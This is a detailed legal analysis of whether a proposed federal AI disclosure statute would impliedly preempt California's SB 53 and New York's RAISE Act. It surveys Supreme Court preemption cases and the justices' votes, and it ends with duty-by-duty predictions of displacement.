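Thomas's argument starts from the text of the Supremacy Clause. A federal law becomes supreme after both houses of Congress pass the same words and the President signs them, or Congress overrides a veto. Nobody votes on the purposes behind those words, and members often have different purposes. A statute is usually a compromise, so a judge who extends it to serve its general aim may give one side something it failed to win in Congress. Thomas thought the Court had done this in *Hines* and again in *Geier*.

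His alternative is somewhat broader than physical impossibility. Thomas would also see a direct conflict when state law forbids something that federal law gives a person a right to do, even though the person could obey both laws by not doing it. *Hillman v. Maretta* (2013) is an example. Warren Hillman had named his wife as the beneficiary of his federal life insurance. They divorced, he remarried, and he died without changing the form. Federal law entitled the former wife to the money, about $125,000, but a Virginia law made her liable to the widow for the same amount.

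All nine justices held that federal law preempted the Virginia rule. The majority reasoned that the rule was an obstacle to Congress's purpose of letting employees choose who would benefit. Thomas reached the same result from the text, because he read it as giving the named beneficiary a right to the proceeds, and Virginia's rule took that right away.

A developer with a provision like that could win Thomas's vote. Its lawyers would have to show that the federal statute gives it a right to withhold a particular fact, not just an exception to the federal duty to publish. If their best evidence was a committee report praising uniform rules, Thomas would almost certainly reject the argument.

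### Virginia Uranium and Garcia

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company wanted to mine a very large uranium deposit in Virginia, which banned uranium mining. Federal law regulates the safety of processing uranium ore and storing the waste, but leaves mining on private land to the states. The company argued that Virginia had really banned mining because it feared the later stages, which only the federal government may regulate for safety. The Supreme Court ruled for Virginia, 6 to 3, without a majority opinion:

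| Opinion | Justices | View |
|---|---|---|
| Lead opinion | Gorsuch, Thomas, Kavanaugh | Courts should not search for Virginia's hidden motive or for unenacted federal purposes |
| Concurrence | Ginsburg, Sotomayor, Kagan | Virginia wins under existing precedents, and the lead opinion's discussion of motive goes further than necessary |
| Dissent | Roberts, Breyer, Alito | A state may not use a mining ban to regulate nuclear safety |

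Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a "brooding federal interest" is never enough for preemption and that a litigant must identify a constitutional or statutory text. He warned that judges who guess at unwritten purposes may upset the compromise Congress enacted. Only three justices signed that opinion, so it did not overrule the obstacle test. The concurring justices found the company's obstacle argument unpersuasive under existing law.

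A majority adopted some of Gorsuch's language the next year in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three restaurant workers of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax withholding forms. The workers had put the same numbers on a federal form that employers use to check whether someone may work in the United States, and federal law restricts how officials may use that form. The workers argued that the prosecutions interfered with a system in which federal officials decide whom to charge for work authorization fraud.

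Kansas won, 5 to 4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that some overlap between state and federal crimes does not come close to proving a conflict. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers", so Kansas could prosecute these workers even if federal prosecutors would have preferred to leave them alone. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, agreed and added that the Court should openly abandon obstacle preemption based on purposes.

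Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that no express clause displaced the Kansas laws. But he thought Congress had reserved to the federal government the power to police work authorization fraud, and that Kansas was in effect policing it.

*Garcia* would make it harder for a developer to challenge a state penalty for a late AI disclosure report merely because federal officials had chosen not to impose one. The developer would have a stronger argument if the federal statute itself restricted state suits. It could point to the test statute's pause on state suits during a federal suit and argue that Congress had written federal priority into law, whereas the workers in *Garcia* could show only that federal officials had a preference. The state could answer that the pause covers only suits under the federal act, not suits under SB 53.

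### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected an unusual use of the Supremacy Clause. FBI agents had raided the wrong house in Georgia, and the family sued under a federal statute that makes the government liable according to state law. A federal appeals court had let the government use the clause to avoid liability if the agents' acts had some connection to federal policy and complied with federal law. The justices saw no conflict between federal and state law, because Congress had adopted state law as the standard.

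*Hencely*, the 2026 case about the bombing at an American base, was a larger test of implied preemption. Fluor, the contractor, relied on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a suit over the death of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military had ordered hatches that opened outward. The Court held that state law could not impose liability on the manufacturer for following the government's precise design.

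Thomas's majority opinion in *Hencely* distinguished the case from *Boyle* by what the government had told the contractor to do. Thomas borrowed an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. A state may still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can provide both. Thomas wrote that Fluor's contract required it to hire Afghans but did not require it to leave the attacker unsupervised. By analogy, a federal law that lists what a safety report must contain does not necessarily conflict with a state law that requires something else.

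The opinion left obstacle preemption in place. It applied *Boyle*'s test, which requires a "significant conflict" with an identifiable federal policy or interest, and found no such conflict. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, who had accepted an implied preemption argument in *Garcia*, could therefore join it. The opinion also cited statutes in which Congress had expressly protected other contractors from suits. California could make the same point about a silent disclosure law, since Congress has often written preemption clauses when it wanted them.

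Alito's dissent, joined by Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, contains the best recent defense of implied preemption. He objected that the majority had stressed express preemption and impossibility as though they were the only kinds. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Court struck down Maryland's tax on the national bank, although no federal provision expressly barred it and nobody suggested the bank could not pay it. In *Crosby*, companies could have complied with both sets of Burma sanctions. Alito argued that the Constitution gives war powers exclusively to the federal government, and that a trial would force a jury to judge military decisions.

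A developer could use Alito's history to show that implied preemption is much older than *Hines*. His main argument would help the developer less, because the Constitution does not reserve AI safety to the federal government as it reserves war. He also agreed that vague federal interests are not enough to displace state law. He cited *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which the justices unanimously let Arizona require its police to check the immigration status of people they had stopped, even though the checks might produce calls and emails that federal officers did not want. A developer that complained about duplicate incident reports would have a similar problem.

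*Durnell*, the Roundup case decided two months later, left implied preemption open. The seven-justice majority relied on the pesticide statute's express preemption clause and said in a footnote that it did not need to consider Monsanto's other argument. Kavanaugh's opinion repeatedly cited the word "Uniformity", the title Congress gave the clause. The test statute has no such title or clause, so a developer would have to find a uniformity objective elsewhere.

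Only the two dissenters, Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, considered whether Monsanto could have obeyed both laws, and they thought it could. Jackson pointed out that federal officials had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval at least six times. She also argued that Monsanto could stop selling Roundup. *Bartlett* had rejected that argument in general but left open cases in which federal and state law both forbid selling a product with inadequate warnings.

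Thomas joined the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Durnell* decision but wrote a concurrence questioning whether agencies can preempt state law. He reasoned that an agency's rule is not the Constitution or a treaty, and that if it counts as one of the "Laws", the agency may be exercising power that belongs to Congress. He accepted that companies should probably not face contradictory commands while courts treat regulations as binding. On that reasoning, he might still let an Under Secretary's rule displace a state duty if the rule forbade the disclosure the state required, but probably not if it only made the duty inconvenient.

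### Where the presumption against preemption stands

No majority has overruled the presumption against preemption, but it may not help California. In *Mensing*, Thomas and three other justices, including Roberts and Alito, questioned it on historical grounds. The Supremacy Clause provides that federal law prevails "notwithstanding" any contrary state law. Eighteenth-century legislatures used similar phrases to tell judges not to strain to reconcile a new statute with an old one. The four justices reasoned that if the clause means the same thing, judges should not strain to read federal law narrowly to benefit a state. A fifth justice, Anthony Kennedy, declined to join that part of the opinion.

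Fifteen years later, Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, still treated the presumption as valid except in exclusively federal fields such as war. The *Durnell* majority decided the case without it, and Jackson mentioned it only when discussing an earlier pesticide decision.

California should therefore treat the presumption as a supporting argument. Lower courts still have to apply the precedents that rely on it, but the presumption would probably make no difference if the federal statute's text clearly displaced or clearly preserved state law.

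### Counting cases and votes

In a rough count of fifteen prominent implied preemption decisions from 2000 to 2026, the Court found at least some preemption in eight: *Geier*, *Crosby*, *Buckman*, *Mensing*, *Arizona*, *Bartlett*, *Hillman* and *Hughes v. Talen Energy* (2016, on electricity prices). It found none in seven: *Sprietsma*, *Wyeth*, *Williamson*, *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011, on hiring unauthorized workers), *Virginia Uranium*, *Garcia* and *Hencely*.

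These fifteen cases don't provide an estimate of a developer's chances. They are well-known cases, not a random sample, and adding a few more could reverse the balance. The Court also mostly picks disputes that have divided lower courts, so easy cases seldom reach it. None of the fifteen concerned a federal law that did little except require companies to disclose information.

The votes of individual justices are slightly more informative. The table shows whether each of the nine who decided *Durnell* in June 2026 would have displaced a state law by implied preemption, excluding rulings based only on impossibility. For *Arizona*, it includes two provisions that the Court struck down as obstacles to federal law, one on seeking work and one on arrests without a warrant.

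| Justice | *Wyeth* (2009) | *Arizona* (2012) | *Hillman* (2013) | *Virginia Uranium* (2019) | *Garcia* (2020) | *Hencely* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thomas | No | No | Yes, from the text alone | No | No | No |
| Alito | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kagan | – | – | Yes | No | Yes | No |
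| Gorsuch | – | – | – | No | No | No |
| Kavanaugh | – | – | – | No | No | Yes |
| Barrett | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Jackson | – | – | – | – | – | No |

Thomas and Gorsuch have called for an end to obstacle preemption based on purposes, so a developer should not count on either without a direct textual conflict. Roberts has been the most receptive. Alito, Sotomayor and Kagan have voted both ways, seemingly depending on the subject. Sotomayor and Kagan accepted implied preemption when Kansas prosecuted immigrant workers, while Alito accepted it for drug labels and military contractors. Kavanaugh's record is also mixed. *Hencely* is the only case in the table for Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Jackson, and it is weak evidence of how they would read a statute that regulates companies.

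If Thomas and Gorsuch both voted for the state, a developer would need five of the other seven votes. Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh look like its best prospects, so it would also have to persuade two of Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson. It might do so with strong evidence of a deliberate federal choice, such as the record in *Geier*, but probably not by arguing that state paperwork slows down the AI industry.

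Such forecasts have a bad record. On the day the Court decided *Hencely*, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), a legal blog post, grouped the justices similarly and suggested that Monsanto might struggle to find five votes in *Durnell*. Monsanto got seven, including Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) noted that the vote did not follow familiar ideological lines. Kavanaugh's opinion would probably have least surprised a commentator who started with the pesticide clause rather than the justices.

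There is a serious practical argument for obstacle preemption. Congress cannot foresee every way in which fifty states might undermine a statute, and a state can often defeat a federal choice without making it impossible to obey both laws. Suppose Congress told developers to share certain vulnerabilities only with a federal office until they had fixed them, but did not expressly forbid wider publication. If a state demanded immediate publication, a developer could comply with both laws by telling the office and the public at the same time, which would make the federal precaution useless. Thomas could avoid that result only if he read the statute as giving developers a right to wait, and its wording might not support that reading.

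Precedent also supports Thomas's critics. Since 1941, Congress has written statutes knowing that courts apply the *Hines* test, and it may have left out some preemption clauses because it expected judges to handle real conflicts. Thomas would reply that Congress can write the clause if it wants one. That demand is reasonable for a new AI statute, whose sponsors have already drafted several such clauses, but harder to justify for statutes that are decades old.

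The first judge to hear the developer's case could not choose between these views, because lower courts must follow Supreme Court precedents until the justices overrule them, even when later opinions have criticized the reasoning. A trial judge in California or New York would therefore still apply *Hines* and *Geier* in light of the warnings in *Garcia* and *Hencely*, and would first ask the developer which federal provision the state duty obstructs.

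## Applying the tests duty by duty

A developer suing under the test statute could look only to sections 2 to 4 for a federal provision that a state duty obstructs. Those sections contain no findings or statement of purpose, so each side would have to infer what Congress wanted from the duties themselves and from any statements members made about them.

### The best case for displacement

The developer's general argument would be that Congress weighed disclosure against security and innovation, settled on a compromise for a national market, and did not leave fifty legislatures free to change it. Supporters of a single federal rulebook have already made much of this argument. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he wanted regulation to keep pace with AI "without undermining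 American innovation", and that the sponsors' summary promised uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* warned Congress that a confusing patchwork of state proposals threatened national goals for AI, and noted that Congress had preempted state rules in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety.

The text of the test statute gives this argument some support. Bullock observed that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. The July bill still follows SB 53 closely, so its departures look deliberate. In section 4, the drafters made three changes that are each more lenient than California's law: they added a ground for redaction, let developers postpone some model reports, and punished only knowing falsehoods.

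But the drafters also shortened California's incident deadline, dropped its injury requirement and added an annual audit, so they were not only reducing developers' duties. The sponsors also promised uniformity for a bill that included section 9. If Congress passed sections 2 to 4 without section 9, a developer would be relying on that promise even though Congress had left out the main provision for carrying it out.

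a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay from a venture capital firm, contends that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders that outweigh their local benefits, but that is a Commerce Clause argument and not a preemption one.

### The best case for the states

California and New York would first point out that a company can comply with federal and state disclosure duties at the same time. A company that owes two governments the same information can give it to both, and if one requires more, it can publish the fuller version. Both state laws provide that their duties are cumulative with those under other laws. Those clauses cannot bind Congress, but they show that the two legislatures expected developers to obey several laws at once.

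The states could also prove that Congress knew about their laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the laws section 9 was aimed at. If Congress then enacted the disclosure duties without a preemption clause, the states could argue, as in *Wyeth*, that its silence suggests it did not intend to preempt their laws, though this inference would be weaker for a new statute. A developer could reply that Congress adopted the state model because it wanted a single national version.

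Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* answers the argument about a national market. The essay accepts that AI crosses state lines and affects national security, but argues that these facts allow Congress to regulate without barring states from doing so. State laws also vary less than critics of the patchwork suggest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, citing laws and bills in five states.

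Bullock (2025) took a middle position in *AI Federalism*. He thought the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, but that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that replaces state law. This was advice to Congress, and a judge cannot adopt it as a rule. But it exposes the main weakness in the developer's general argument, since an interest in one national standard cannot by itself explain why a particular state duty should be preempted. The states have the stronger case on that general argument, and a developer would do better to challenge particular duties.

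### Clues in the federal text

Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. A developer would read this as a decision that federal coverage should shrink as computing gets cheaper, so that companies behind the frontier are left unregulated. In SB 53, however, the California Legislature declared that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be needed.

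The states could answer that an office with limited staff has good reason to stop supervising smaller companies even if it has no objection to a state supervising them. That answer is more convincing at first, but later decisions could weaken it. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least once every two years and publish a determination with its basis. A developer would have the kind of official explanation that Honda had in *Geier* if the Under Secretary raised a threshold because the companies it released posed no catastrophic risk, but not if the stated reason was inflation or a shortage of staff.

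Section 4(i) lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and section 4(c) has developers send them redacted audit reports. The states would argue that this shows Congress did not want to keep safety information from them. The developer would reply that Congress chose one official in each state and one secure federal channel, whereas California and New York direct incident reports to other offices, where more people might see them.

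The opt-in clause favors the states overall, because a second copy of a report doesn't stop an attorney general from using the federal channel. That channel might also never become available. Attorneys general opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write under section 3(e), and an Under Secretary who disliked state involvement could decide not to write them.

The delayed start of the federal duties could also support a preemption argument. The federal framework, audit and registration duties would not start until a year after enactment, about six months after the deadline for the federal minimums. A developer could argue that Congress wanted to give companies that year to prepare, as the Department of Transportation gave carmakers time by phasing in airbags and other restraints, and that the state duties take the year away.

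That argument is weak for a company that SB 53 has covered since January 2026, because it already has a framework to revise. The timetable also suggests a more ordinary reason for the delay, since developers would need to see the federal minimums before writing documents that meet them. A judge would want some evidence that Congress meant to leave a year in which no law required a framework. The delay therefore helps the states, though mostly during the first year.

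### Publishing and following a framework

In the predictions below, *low* means that courts would find the duty displaced in fewer than about one case in five, *moderate* means between one in five and one in two, and *high* means more than one in two. The predictions rest on judgment rather than statistics because no court has decided a case like this one. They assume that Congress passes sections 2 to 4 without a committee report explaining its choices, that the Under Secretary has not yet written regulations that bear on the dispute, and that the Supreme Court keeps the current tests.

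The likelihood that a federal law would displace the duty to publish a framework is **low**. A developer can cover the nine federal topics and the ten state topics in one document, and it keeps most of its freedom over the content. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. As Bullock noted, xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

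The federal list has no separate entry for applying mitigations, but the omission looks more like an editing mistake than a deliberate choice. Section 2 defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a federal framework has to deal with mitigations anyway. One of the nine topics also refers to "such mitigation", as if an earlier entry had covered it. A developer might argue that Congress left the entry out to keep safeguards private, but the rest of the text doesn't support that.

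The extra federal ground for redaction, "risk-prevention mechanisms", gives the developer a better argument. Suppose a framework states how many employees review conversations that a safety filter has flagged. Section 4(f) would let the developer redact that number even if none of California's grounds applied.

A court would probably accept that Congress added this ground on purpose. Section 4(l) also requires the Under Secretary to leave risk-prevention mechanisms out of annual reports to Congress, which suggests the drafters considered them sensitive. Once California forced the developer to publish the number, the federal permission to withhold it would have no practical effect anywhere.

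However, section 4(f) applies only when a developer publishes something "pursuant to this section", meaning section 4, so California could argue that Congress decided only what a developer may leave out of its federal publications. Without a committee report, the developer also could not show whether Congress was protecting the public from attackers or companies from embarrassment. The likelihood of displacement is **moderate** for this narrow group of facts, and displacement would not affect the rest of the framework.

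The duty to follow the framework is less vulnerable to preemption than it may seem. Companies usually have a stronger objection to a duty that governs what they do and not just what they disclose, but the test statute imposes the same duty, and the developer chooses the commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. That flexibility would help California in court, because a duty that a developer can rewrite is unlikely to obstruct a federal purpose.

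The remaining objection would be to duplicate penalties. Suppose a developer's framework promised that outside experts would test every model for biological weapons risks, and the developer released a model without that test. California and New York could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If a court treated the lapse as continuing for ten days, the federal maximum would be $10 million. But under *Garcia*, overlapping penalties alone are a poor basis for preemption, so the likelihood of preemption is **low**.

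### Model reports

For each new model, a developer can publish one report that satisfies all three laws, because the required contents are nearly the same. The federal version must be machine-readable, which California and New York allow. For ordinary releases, the likelihood of displacement is **low**.

Confidential deployments are different. Suppose a developer gives a new model to thirty electricity companies so that they can repair flaws in their control systems before criminals get a similar tool. The companies agree to keep the model secret. Section 4(d) would let the developer postpone its public report, but California and New York would require one by the day the companies received the model. The developer could redact sensitive details, but even a heavily redacted report would reveal to criminals that the model existed.

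This is probably the developer's best obstacle argument under the test statute, because the text gives security as the reason for the delay. Congress allowed the delay only if the developer gives the Under Secretary the report at once. This looks like a deliberate compromise between oversight and secrecy, and a state that demanded immediate publication would undo it for the whole country.

The states would argue that section 4(d), read literally, delays only the federal report, because it defers "the report required under this subsection". Justices Thomas and Gorsuch might well agree. The states could also interpret their redaction rules broadly enough to let the developer temporarily withhold the entire report, which would remove the conflict. If they insisted on publication, the likelihood of displacement would be **high**, though only slightly better than even. SB 53's exception for federal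 contracts would not avoid the dispute, because the electricity companies are private.

### Incident reports and internal-use summaries

The likelihood of implied displacement is **low** for incident reports, because one early report can satisfy all three laws and both states can choose to accept federal reporting instead. There might be no federal reporting channel for the first 180 days, so displacing the state duties then would leave developers with nobody to report to except the police in an emergency.

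The developer's strongest objection would concern secrecy. Section 4(g) limits access to the federal copy, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

Both states expressly exempt these reports from public records requests. Section 4 contains no exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act, though that act's general protection for confidential business information would probably cover much of the material. Section 5 does contain a specific exemption, for assessments by licensed verifiers, which shows that the drafters knew how to write one. A developer would therefore struggle to show that the state filings upset a careful federal system of secrecy.

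California's internal-use summaries also have a **low** likelihood of displacement. The test statute would require the same kind of summary on the same three-month schedule. If the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule, the developer could adopt it in California by giving written notice, provided the schedule was reasonable. New York's office would have to agree to the change, so a developer there might have to submit summaries on two schedules, which would be inconvenient but hardly an obstacle.

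A developer writes these summaries itself and can leave out technical details that a general account of the risk does not need. This weakens an objection it might raise, that the summaries describe unreleased models foreign governments would like to know about. A state regulation that required those technical details would be more vulnerable to preemption than the current law.

### New York's office and its filing requirement

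Since New York's disclosure statement largely matches the federal one, the likelihood is **low** for the duty to file.

The fees differ more. Federal fees would cover only the cost of running the register. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) makes large developers share all direct and indirect costs of administering the entire act. If the state hired a large staff, a company could receive a substantial bill for a second regulator. The company might call that a tax on a federally supervised business, but nothing in the test statute limits what a state may charge, so the likelihood of displacement is again **low**.

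New York's bar on developing, deploying or operating a model without a current filing is more vulnerable to preemption. A company that had registered with the Under Secretary could argue that it had met the federal condition for operating and that a state may not add another. In *Castle v. Hayes Freight Lines* (1954), the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not suspend a federally certified trucking company from its highways for repeatedly overloading its trucks, though the state could still punish the violations with ordinary penalties. By analogy, New York could fine a developer for failing to file but could not shut down its model.

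The analogy is imperfect because a federal certificate authorized the trucking company to operate, whereas the Under Secretary would only receive a form and a fee, without judging the developer's fitness. New York's stated penalty is also only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, after notice and a hearing. The likelihood of displacement is **moderate** if New York tried to stop a federally registered developer from operating, and low if it only collected the daily penalty.

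Nobody can rate New York's future rules yet. The office may consider requiring developers to provide information after an incident, have plans for sharing information, and send their frameworks to the office. Sending a framework would be little burden for a developer that had already published it. Requiring a developer to publish details of a recent incident might undermine confidential federal reporting, particularly if attackers could still use the weakness that caused the incident.

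### False statements to the public and to federal officials

The state bans also cover false statements in interviews and other public remarks, which section 4(e) does not address. Nothing in the federal text suggests that Congress wanted to protect such statements, and states have long punished companies that mislead the public. The likelihood that the federal law would displace this part of the bans is therefore **low**.

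The developer has a somewhat better argument when the false statement is in a published model report. The federal ban applies only if the developer knows the statement is inaccurate, while California and New York could punish an honest mistake if it was material and unreasonable. The developer could argue that Congress required knowledge so that companies would report preliminary findings without fear of a penalty for every error. That purpose is plausible, but the test statute does not state it. The states also excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, which covers most errors a careful developer would make. The likelihood of displacement remains **low**, though higher than for an interview.

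If the developer lied only in a confidential filing to the Under Secretary, the likelihood of displacement would be **high**. The state's case would depend entirely on a company's dealings with a federal agency, as the patients' case did in *Buckman*. Federal law can also punish the lie without state help, because lying to a federal agency can be a crime and section 4(k) sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for false information in a registration statement.

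Unlike the patients in *Buckman*, the states could point out that Congress had authorized their attorneys general to enforce section 4, so it evidently did not want the federal government to police these filings alone. But that authority comes with notice requirements and a pause when the federal government sues, and a state suing under its own law would avoid both. A court would probably tell the state attorney general to use the federal procedure. California would therefore lose little if this part of the state ban were displaced, as long as its attorney general had been able to opt in.

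If both states accepted federal incident reports in place of their own, New York could more easily sue over a false statement in one. It would still require a copy of each report, so it could base its case on a lie told directly to its office. California would not require a copy, so it would have trouble showing that its case was about anything other than a federal filing.

### Duties with no federal counterpart

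California and New York would require frameworks and internal-use summaries from some companies that the test statute does not treat as large, such as the software business with $2 billion in revenue but only $600 million in AI spending. The likelihood of displacement for such a company would be **low** at enactment. Under *Sprietsma*, a federal decision not to require something does not by itself bar states from requiring it. To show displacement, the company would need a stated rationale for the $1 billion spending threshold, and there is none.

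The likelihood could rise to **moderate** if the Under Secretary, in a regulation issued after public comment, raised a threshold after concluding that the released companies did not present catastrophic risk. A state would then be demanding catastrophic risk plans from companies that the federal government had formally found not to need them. California could answer that it only asks each company to explain its approach, and that a company with no such risks can do so briefly. Its legislature might also change the threshold, since the state endorsed "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" in its own findings.

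California's whistleblower protections have no federal counterpart in sections 2 to 4. Because they cover reports to federal authorities, they would probably help the Under Secretary learn about violations. The likelihood of displacement is **low**, but an employee's right to disclose would not override federal laws on classified information.

### Restoring sections 5 to 8

The full U.S. House bill would do much more than require disclosure. Under section 5, developers in the bill's top tier would have to hire a federally licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have fourteen days to report what it planned to do.

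With these sections restored but section 9 still missing, most predictions would stay the same. The federal license belongs to the verifier and does not authorize anyone to release a model, so a developer could not claim that a state was overriding federal approval. If the verifier recommended a safeguard that differed from the published framework, the developer could publish a revision and then adopt the safeguard. Despite its title, section 6 ("Cumulative obligations") would not help the states, because it only adds together the federal duties for different sizes of developer.

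The likelihood that federal law displaces California's demand to publish redacted information would rise from moderate to **high** in one situation, where the Under Secretary has already upheld the redaction. Under section 5(j), a state attorney general who has opted in may challenge a redaction in a verifier's report as too broad, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days whether it is proper. If the Under Secretary upheld a decision to hide how a safety filter works, and California then required the developer to publish the same fact in its framework, the developer could point to a formal federal decision about that fact.

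These sections would matter more for Illinois than for the other two states because of its audit duty. A very large developer could argue that Congress wanted licensed verifiers to judge its safeguards and that a second audit by someone without a federal license would cause confusion. The states would also have a new argument, since section 5(q) expressly protects licensed verifiers from liability under "Federal and State law". The drafters named state law there because they wanted to displace it, so their silence about safety frameworks and incident reports is stronger evidence that they did not want to displace state duties on those subjects.

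Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order normally lapses after 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., can review these orders, and its decisions can be appealed to the federal appeals court there.

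Under Section 8(l), federal bodies and officials can limit a model on that ground only through this procedure. The section does not mention states. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes the restriction as one on "any federal actor". A state could fairly argue that Congress listed the officials it wanted to restrain and left states out.

A developer would point to the next sentence, which provides that "no other provision of law" authorizes such an action, and might claim that this includes state law. But the sentence refers to the actions described in the previous one, which are all actions by federal officials. The developer's stronger argument is that Congress created the hearings, deadlines and single court to protect developers from hasty shutdowns, and that this protection would be much less useful if a state could suspend the same model without them.

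No duty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act raises this problem, because neither state suspends models for being too dangerous. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer. Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. If New York revived that rule and used it to halt a model during an emergency, the likelihood of displacement would be **moderate** with section 8 in force. It would be **high** if the Secretary had already examined the danger and lifted a federal order. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could raise the same issue if a judge considered restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

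### Striking one duty and leaving the rest

A developer that convinced a court that one duty was preempted would still have to obey the others. Bullock gives the example of electricity, where courts held that the Federal Power Act impliedly preempted most state regulation of interstate wholesale sales, but states kept control of retail sales and many other parts of the business.

A court could divide the state AI laws even more finely. Suppose the developer that supplied the thirty electricity companies asked a judge to block all of SB 53. If its only good argument concerned the confidential deployment, the judge could bar California from penalizing it for delaying the report on that deployment. The developer would still have to publish reports on its ordinary releases, follow its framework and tell the state about serious incidents.

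SB 53's severability clause expressly covers an invalid "application" of a provision as well as an invalid provision. New York's clause refers only to invalid parts of the text, from a single clause up to a whole section. The difference should matter little in a preemption case, because federal law displaces a state duty only as far as the two conflict. A judge can leave New York's model report provision in place and bar the state from enforcing it where it conflicts with federal law.

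Some duties depend on others. Large developers must summarize in each model report the risk assessments they did under their framework. If a court held that federal law displaced the state framework duty, a developer might argue that it no longer had to include this summary. California could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, so a framework written to satisfy federal law would qualify. The ban on misleading the public about compliance could survive by the same argument.

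### The predictions

| State duty | Test statute alone | With sections 5 to 8 restored | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Low | Low | One document can satisfy all three laws |
| Publish safeguard details that only federal law lets a developer redact | Moderate | Moderate; high if the Under Secretary has upheld the redaction | The drafters added a redaction ground that the states lack |
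| Follow the framework | Low | Low | Federal law requires the same, and the developer can revise its commitments |
| Publish reports on ordinary model releases | Low | Low | The contents are nearly identical |
| Publish reports on confidential security deployments | High | High | Publication would defeat the federal option to wait |
| Report incidents | Low | Low | One report can go to every office |
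| Send California internal-use summaries | Low | Low | Federal law requires a similar summary |
| File a statement with New York and pay its fees | Low | Low | A second filing obstructs nothing |
| Stop operating in New York if the state filing is missing | Moderate | Moderate | The state would be halting a federally registered developer |
| Avoid false statements to the public | Low | Low | States have long punished them |
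| Avoid false statements made only to a federal agency | High | High | The case would depend on a federal filing |
| State duties on companies below the federal threshold | Low; moderate if the Under Secretary later finds that they pose no catastrophic risk | Same | The original threshold has no stated rationale |
| Protect whistleblowers in California | Low | Low | Reports to federal authorities help federal enforcement |
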